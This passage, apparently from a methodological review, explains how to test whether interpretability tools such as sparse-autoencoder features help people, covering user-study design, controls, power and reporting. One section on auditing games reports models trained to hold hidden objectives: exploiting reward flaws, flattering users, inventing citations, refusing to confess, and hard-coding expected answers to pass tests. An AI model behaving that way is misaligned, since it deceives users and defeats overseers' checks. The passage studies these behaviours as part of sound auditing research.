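For their main study, Colin and colleagues chose two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, a common kind of image network. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had been trained on labelled photographs. The other four were general-purpose foundation models about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had been trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

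To get comparable features, the team used the same 559 images for every model and kept the three features that mattered most to each image's classification. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

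A click's score depends on the new image's heatmap. Some features are active on a small patch and others across much of the image, so the raw heatmap values are not comparable. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[8pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

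A click on a pixel with the mean activation scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest activation scores 1. Suppose a feature is active on a small patch, so 80% of the pixels have below-average activation. A click on a pixel with a higher activation than 90% of the image's pixels then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but clicks at random positions average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 only if half the pixels lie below the mean. In the example, the average is 0.35. The score therefore somewhat underrates features that are active in a small area, although models with more such features still scored higher.

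The team scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. CLIP calculates this similarity by turning text and images into comparable vectors. Descriptions paired with another feature's images score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between descriptions that different people wrote for the same feature.

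| Model | Clicks (0 to 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The result is clear for these models, but it is weak evidence about training on labels in general, because ViT-B is the only model of its size that learned from labels. ViT-S scored less than one point above CLIP and DINOv3 on clicks.

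Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to performance on standard vision tasks. But with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, so the data do not rule out a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

A user study should report confidence separately from its other measures, as the DINOv2 row shows. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these features came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Someone who had collected only confidence ratings would have picked DINOv2 as the easiest model to understand.

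### What counts as the right answer

Both tasks compare people's responses with a reference that may be wrong. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that estimates where a feature is active by hiding random parts of the image. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, the models' scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

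CLIP is an awkward choice for scoring descriptions because it is also one of the models being tested, so the team repeated the scoring with six other text-and-image models. ViT-S and ViT-B always had the two highest scores, and SigLIP always had the lowest. CLIP usually came third, but it fell to fifth when the team used BLIP for scoring.

A description can also be plausible and wrong. If nine crops show turtle shells, "turtle shell" will score well even if the feature responds to any cracked surface, including dry mud. Agreement between participants does not rule out this mistake, because several people may draw the same wrong conclusion from the same pictures. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is only a proxy and see no reliable way to test free-form descriptions directly against these models. An indirect test of how much the words convey would be to give the descriptions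 to a second group, who see none of the pictures, and ask them to click on new images.

The clicking task would also benefit from a control like the one that exposed the problem with two choices. The team selected features that matter to an image's classification, so many probably lie on the main object. A participant who always clicked on the main object might score well without understanding the features.

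### Predicting the model's output

Someone who can locate and name a feature may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

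The study used two tasks. In forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. Hong and Roth later used the same before-and-after order to test a language model's explanations of its own answers.

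Several precautions kept other skills out of the score. In forward simulation, students were tested on different inputs from the ones explained, because many explanations give away the output. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well by working out the true answer. They also had to answer every question, since letting them skip some would favour explanations that cover only a few cases.

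Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, and only two had a significant effect. LIME, which assigns a weight to each of the most important parts of the input, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation but lowered it by 2.6 points in forward simulation. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input.

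These results are tentative and have held up less well than the study's design. The 95% intervals extend about 9 or 10 points either side of each estimate, so the difference between the two prototype results could be due to chance. The paper also reports twenty comparisons in its main results, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

Researchers can also change the feature instead of the input and ask people to predict the effect. Ross and colleagues (2021) did this with a task called interactive reconstruction, in which participants adjust a generative model's learned features until its output matches a target. For a language model latent, a simple equivalent would be to show people two answers to the same prompt, one written with the latent amplified, and ask which is which. People who understand what the latent does should be able to tell.

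### How correct an explanation has to be

Many researchers measure faithfulness instead of running user studies, assuming that more faithful explanations help people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants.

Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The right answer was A if one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak, and B if it contained an added valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap's highlight sideways so that it overlapped the stretch with the added peak or valley by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Each participant saw only one level of overlap and completed 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test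 trials without it.

| Overlap with the real stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit both no loss and a loss of nearly 15 points. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold.

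The plateau in the last result may simply mean that the explanations had already become useless at 70% overlap. Participants were only 4.4 points above guessing at that level, so the further drop of 10 points or more that the researchers ruled out was hardly possible anyway.

A gain in correctness on a proxy metric can therefore matter a great deal to users or not at all. Raising the overlap from 70% to 100% turned a nearly useless explanation into one that helped many people. Raising it from 55% to 70% would also improve the metric, but it made no detectable difference to participants. Even among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 28 got fewer than 16 of the 20 test trials right.

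The experiment also shows that prediction and naming are different abilities. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 trials right. Only 12 of them could name the pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of those 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, but a researcher who measured only prediction would have assumed that all 23 knew it.

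Baer and colleagues did not use a real model, and their AI never made a mistake. They also tested only one kind of error, a shifted highlight. Real explanations can be wrong in other ways, so the percentages do not apply to other faithfulness scores.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People often need an explanation most when the model is mistaken. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of whether they notice. If a model is right 80% of the time, a participant who accepts every prediction will also be right 80% of the time. A better score is

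$$D = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{right})$$

where "flag" means that the participant calls the prediction wrong. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, as does someone who flags half of the predictions at random.

*HIVE* (2021) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers, including the prototype-based ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were incorrect, and they were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious problem for prototypes because their appeal is that a user can check the match by eye.

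Poor results in a user study may be partly due to its questions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which opinions differ widely. It also points out that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without activation values, which is not how many of these classifiers reach a decision. Without those values, participants couldn't tell how strongly each prototype matched, which is evidence the classifier uses.

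In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income and an interpretability tool to examine it with. Six participants used plots from an additive model, and the other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The researchers had deliberately built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Chang, Tan and colleagues traced the same kind of artefact, a sudden drop in risk, to missing values in hospital records.

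Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age. Another participant saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, Kaur and colleagues asked what the axes of the plots meant. For plots of single inputs, which include the curves of an additive model, only 1.9% described the score axis accurately and another 7.5% were partly right. These figures may understate how many people understood the axis, since 43% just repeated its label and some of them may have known more than they wrote. But nearly half gave descriptions that showed no understanding. An additive model's curves are among the easiest learned features to display, but people may still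 be unable to read a clear plot of them.

### Why ratings of clarity and trust are not enough

Ratings are easy to collect and can measure, for example, whether people would want to use a tool. They cannot show whether an explanation is accurate, because participants do not see how the model actually produced its output and can judge only whether the explanation seems sensible.

Hase and Bansal asked students how well each explanation showed why the network had made its prediction. Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers. In the film review task, raising a rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of four explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions.

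In the experiment with curves, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those with the least correct heatmaps, who performed close to chance. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly hardly at all otherwise. If this holds more widely, ratings are least informative about bad explanations, which are the ones a study most needs to detect.

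Kaur and colleagues made some explanations nonsensical by swapping the names of the inputs, so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. People who saw these explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably. People's opinions of a model may therefore not predict what they would decide to do with it.

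Confidence is not always misplaced. In the same survey, people who were more confident that they understood the plots did read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). This is a reason to measure confidence for each answer and compare it with the result. If participant $i$ gives answer $j$ a probability $c_{ij}$ of being right, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the participant's overconfidence across $n$ answers is

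$$\text{OC}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(c_{ij} - o_{ij}\right)$$

Overconfidence is a participant's average confidence minus their accuracy, so someone who is 90% sure of every answer and gets 60% right scores 0.3. Someone who says 60% every time and gets 60% right scores 0 but cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so researchers should also check whether confidence is higher on correct answers. They can't calculate overconfidence from ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, because nobody knows what success rate a "4" stands for.

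### Finding a hidden flaw

Auditing games are among the tests closest to real use. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask teams who do not know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers. Three teams found it.

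Those three teams could use SAE latents and search the model's training data, while the fourth could do neither. The game shows that auditors with enough access can uncover such an objective, but not how much the latents contributed.

Measuring what the latents contribute requires the same kind of investigator to do the task with and without them. This is difficult with people, who cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

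The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model it was studying. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many openings for the studied model to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model they trained.

SAEs seemed to help with one version of the model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 8 of 16 investigations with SAE latents, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting. If the latents made no difference, a gain this large would occur less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this case from 56 models after seeing the results. It is still plausible that the latents helped, because they concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about policy. Three other tools did better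 on this model, with 14 or 15 successes.

In another case, relevant latents did not help the agent. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. Some of the SAE's latents were about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating, even though the latent descriptions may have been accurate.

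Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can reveal relevant evidence without improving the investigation. The size of the gap may be specific to this agent, a relatively small model, and to how the team filtered the latents before showing them. Experienced human auditors might get more from the same latents, or they might waste time on irrelevant ones. Measuring this would require enough models for each auditor to work on some with the latents and others without, and never on the same model twice.

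## How a user study should be designed

A user study that measures the right outcome can still mislead if it compares the feature with the wrong alternative or tests too few people or features. The team has to make most of these choices before recruiting anyone.

Suppose a team has trained an SAE on a language model and claims that its descriptions of latents help safety testers predict the effects of amplifying a latent. In each trial, a tester reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one the model wrote with a latent amplified, so a tester who guesses would be right half the time on average.

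### The claim and the intended users

The team should state a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Testers who read the description pick the amplified answer more often than testers who do not." This claim names the users, the task and the comparison, whereas "Our latents are interpretable" is too vague to disprove. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, criticizes researchers for instead testing explanations against every criterion they can think of that is unrelated to a task.

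The claim also needs one main outcome, chosen in advance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations improved how well people felt they understood a model, but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding. A team that measured both and reported whichever improved would often report a positive result.

Participants should come from the group that the claim is about. Crowdworkers cost less than safety testers, but they can show only whether the descriptions help lay people. Researchers should also ask participants about their technical background. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, a review of 220 user-study papers, Peters and Carman note that people with such a background repeatedly respond to explanations differently from others. Many papers give readers too little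 information to judge who took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists age, gender and familiarity with AI among the details that user studies fail to report.

### No explanation, a placebo and a simple rival

One group of testers should get no description. They may still score 60%, because amplified answers often read oddly. If testers with descriptions score 70%, the descriptions account for only 10 of the 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

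Another group should get a placebo, an explanation that looks informative but is not, because any extra text, true or not, may make people read more carefully or feel more certain. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included such a control in a study of 796 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten pairs of models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. For each model, a bar chart showed which inputs mattered most, and the participant judged which model would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both were tested on New York prices, so the New York model was always the right answer.

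Some participants saw real charts from SHAP or from two simple linear models, ridge and lasso regression. For the placebo group, the researchers chose the importances at random. Half the conditions used 19 numeric inputs ("dense" data), and the other half added eight inputs, most of them categorical ("sparse" data).

| Source of the chart | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
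| Random importances (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group saw random charts that contained no information about the models, yet they did clearly better than guessing on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions told them not to. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten dense pairs and six of the ten sparse pairs, which almost exactly matches the group's scores. They did not test this explanation separately.

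The best result, SHAP on sparse data, is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the random charts used as a placebo. Ridge regression is 13.5 points worse than random charts. The experiment had no group without charts, so it cannot show whether the random charts changed anyone's decisions.

A study needs both a placebo and a no-description control because a placebo can mislead people. For the safety testers, a suitable placebo would be the description of a different latent, similar in length and style. Suppose they score 62% with the right description, 52% with the placebo and 60% with no description. The right description beats the placebo by 10 points, but 8 of those points arise because the placebo lowered scores. If they instead scored 60% with the placebo and 52% with no description, even a wrong description would help nearly as much as the right one.

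The last comparison is with a simple alternative that might do the same job. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real uses that had motivated them. It also describes a task based on peer review, in which the researchers highlighted phrases that were similar in a submitted paper and a reviewer's profile, without explaining any model. These highlights led to better results than either model explanations or no explanation. The researchers were testing their own method and had not yet tried it in realistic conditions, but comparing model explanations only with no explanation would not have revealed that a simpler aid worked better. In a study of learned features, the testers could be given a list of the words that occur unusually often in texts that activate the latent, which can be produced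 without a language model.

Such comparisons are uncommon. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) covers 607 papers and concludes that most user studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. It also finds that the participants and settings in most studies bear little resemblance to the real users and settings that the explanations are for.

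### How many participants

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the team wants to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% correct. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If every answer came from a different person, each group would need about

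$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4\big)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

It is cheaper to ask each person several questions, but answers from the same person are not independent, since a skilled tester tends to get most of them right. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this similarity as the share of the variation in answers that is due to differences between people. With $m$ trials per person, the required number of answers grows by the design effect:

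$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 trials and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs 353 × 2.9 ≈ 1,024 answers, or 52 people. A team that treated all answers as independent would recruit only 18 people per group and have far less power than it planned for.

Each additional trial per person helps less. With 100 trials each, the team would still need 39 people per group, and no number of trials could bring this below 36. The result also depends on $\rho$, which the team can only guess beforehand. If $\rho$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, each group needs 85 people. A small pilot study can give a rough estimate of $\rho$. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recommends moving from smaller to larger studies, as medical researchers do, but observes that the publishing culture discourages large studies of existing methods, especially when the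 methods fail.

A study with four groups (descriptions, no descriptions, a placebo and a rival) needs 208 people. If the descriptions are really 10 points better than each alternative, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference in any one comparison, but its chance of detecting all three could be as low as 40%. To guarantee an 80% chance of detecting all three, the team would need about 79 people per group, or 316 in total.

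Few researchers report such calculations. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of the 220 papers gave no justification for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Even so, 68.2% of all the papers drew conclusions about users or people in general. This figure may overstate the problem, because a paper counted if it had a single broad sentence, even if the rest was more careful.

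### Features are a sample too

To make a claim about the SAE's latents in general, the team has to sample them at random, as it would for inspection by eye. Before anyone reads the descriptions, the team should draw the sample from all latents that meet a stated rule, such as firing on at least one token in 100,000. Every group should see the same latents.

The number of latents also limits how precisely a study can measure the benefit of descriptions, however many people take part. Suppose descriptions improve accuracy by 10 points on average, but the true benefit varies between latents with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some descriptions help a lot and others do harm. If the study tests $F$ randomly chosen latents, the choice of latents adds a standard error of $15/\sqrt{F}$ points to the estimated benefit.

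The table shows roughly how this affects a comparison with 52 people per group and 20 trials per person. The last column assumes that descriptions have no benefit on average and that the team analyses the data as if the latents in the study were the only ones that mattered.

| Latents in the study | Standard error from the choice of latents | Chance of detecting a real 10-point benefit | Chance of a false positive if the analysis ignores the choice |
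|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 points | 26% | 36% |
| 20 | 3.4 points | 54% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 74% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.8 points | 79% | 6% |

With five latents, the team would wrongly announce a general effect about a third of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Recruiting more people would raise this error rate, because the study would measure the peculiarities of those five latents more precisely. The team can fix this with little extra effort by giving each tester a different random selection from a pool of several hundred latents, matched across the groups, instead of showing everyone the same 20.

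The analysis should treat both people and latents as random samples. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when tester $i$ is right about latent $j$, and $x_i$ is 1 for testers who see descriptions and 0 for those who do not, a suitable model is

$$\log \frac{P(y_{ij} = 1)}{P(y_{ij} = 0)} = \mu + \theta x_i + a_i + b_j + d_j x_i$$

The term $\mu$ sets the overall level, $a_i$ is the tester's ability, and $b_j$ is how easy the latent is without a description. The average benefit of descriptions is $\theta$, and $d_j$ is how far the benefit for latent $j$ differs from that average. The term $d_j$ is easy to forget, but it produces the false positives in the table.

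Dinu and colleagues fitted a model with terms for people and for items, which were the Airbnb listings used in the ten comparisons. Items varied more than people. Even on a cautious estimate, the standard deviation between items was 0.59 on the log-odds scale of the equation, enough to move accuracy from 50% to 64%. Their model had no equivalent of $d_j$, so it allowed some items to be easier than others but did not allow an explanation to help more on some items than on others. This matters with only ten items, because if participants did follow the displayed error, a single pair accounts for the whole difference between the placebo group's scores of 50% and 60%.

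### Exclusions, preregistration and analysis

Researchers often remove participants who seem inattentive, and this can create a false effect. Suppose that testers with and without descriptions both average 62%. Reading descriptions is tiring, so a fifth of the testers who have them fail an attention check at the end. Those testers averaged 50%, so removing them raises their group's average to 65%. If nobody in the other group fails, the descriptions now appear to add 3 points.

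A safer procedure is to run attention checks before participants learn which group they are in, and to apply the same exclusion rule to everyone. The team should report how many people it removed from each group and repeat the analysis with those people included.

It should also preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should state:

- the claim and the main outcome;
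- how the team will recruit people and sample latents, and how many of each;
- the rule for excluding participants;
- the statistical model and the comparisons that will decide the result.

Without an analysis plan set in advance, readers cannot tell whether the reported comparison was the only one run or the best of twenty. Analyses outside the plan are welcome if the paper labels them as exploratory.

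Sharing the data lets others check these choices. Collins argues in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that sharing should be easy because most such experiments use artificial tasks and collect little sensitive information, but that the main publishing venues hardly encourage it.

### Larger gains in weaker studies

These precautions matter more when the real effect is small, as it seems to be for explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made classification decisions. People who received an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who received the predictions without explanations was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Most of the benefit therefore came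 from the predictions, and a study whose only control group works unaided would overstate the effect of the explanations.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. Common problems were the lack of an analysis plan, exclusions after people had been assigned to groups, and missing details about how the researchers had assigned them. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.28 where the risk was high. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

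In the example with safety testers, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of roughly 1.6 points. A study with 52 people per group would detect this less than 10% of the time, and reliable detection would take about 1,900 people per group. The smaller study would need an observed gain of about 7 points to reach significance, so if the true gain is 1.6 points, any significant positive result will exaggerate it more than fourfold, even if the study is otherwise done correctly.

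The link between bias and larger gains is tentative, because only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias and the comparison with people who worked alone showed no such pattern. Haag also left out studies in which people predict a model's output, as the safety testers do. The 0.09 is therefore a reason to plan for small effects, but it doesn't estimate how much descriptions of latents help.

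### Research that can do without participants

Not everyone accepts that work on learned features needs studies like this. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the papers they surveyed invented methods, and they want researchers to focus less on that and more on definitions, evaluation with people and practical use. But they mainly criticize methods that claim to help somebody, and they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

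This exemption is reasonable, but whether a paper qualifies depends on what it claims, not on its field. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves criticise papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" without defining what a concept is. If a team studying model internals says that its features help people oversee a model, it has made a claim about people and needs evidence from them.

Others defend using low-effort proxy measures early in a method's development. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the view that quick, informal experiments give useful feedback long before rigorous frameworks are ready. They reply that deep learning could progress this way because better predictions were easy to measure, whereas explanation research has no comparably clear signal of progress.

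The best argument for judging features without a formal user study is cost. The human tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel cost at least $15 per unit. At that price, testing every latent in the largest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained would cost about $2 million. A team may train dozens of SAEs before it settles on one, so testing them all this way would be too expensive while developing a method.

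A proxy is good enough for choosing between versions of a method if it ranks them as people would. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing this by treating each proxy as a hypothesis about performance on a particular task. The Machine Interpretability Score for image models passed this kind of test for its own task. Such evidence can go out of date, as it did for NPMI when researchers moved from classical to neural topic models. A team should therefore test its proxy with people again when the method changes substantially.

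Practitioners also lack good alternatives. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 11.8% had run a user study for a recent project, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many teams need a simpler method than a full experiment.

### A minimum report without a user study

A team that runs no user study can still use four short statements to tell readers what its evidence covers. Each could take the form shown here for an imaginary SAE.

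1. *What the team sampled.* "We drew 100 latents at random from the 9,400, out of 16,384, that fired on at least one token in 100,000. For each, we took four examples from every decile of activation. We chose the six latents shown in the paper for their clarity."

2. *Who judged.* "One language model wrote the descriptions and another scored them. Two of the authors rated 50 latents without knowing the scores or each other's ratings, and they agreed on 41."

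3. *Which controls the team ran.* "We repeated the scoring with descriptions swapped between latents and with an SAE trained on a randomly initialised model. We retrained the SAE with two other seeds. We did not compare the latents with a simple probe."

4. *Which claims remain untested.* "We have not tested whether the language model uses these latents, or whether the descriptions help anyone outside our team."

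Papers are most likely to omit the last statement, because it can make them look weaker. Srinivas (2026), one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, says in a personal commentary, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that a paper need not meet every item on their checklist, which includes a test of faithfulness and an evaluation with real users. The possible exception is that authors should consider removing claims that are hard to falsify. An untested claim can stay if the paper makes clear that it is untested and how someone could test it. The abstract should include the same qualification, because "helps people oversee the model" would otherwise look like a result.
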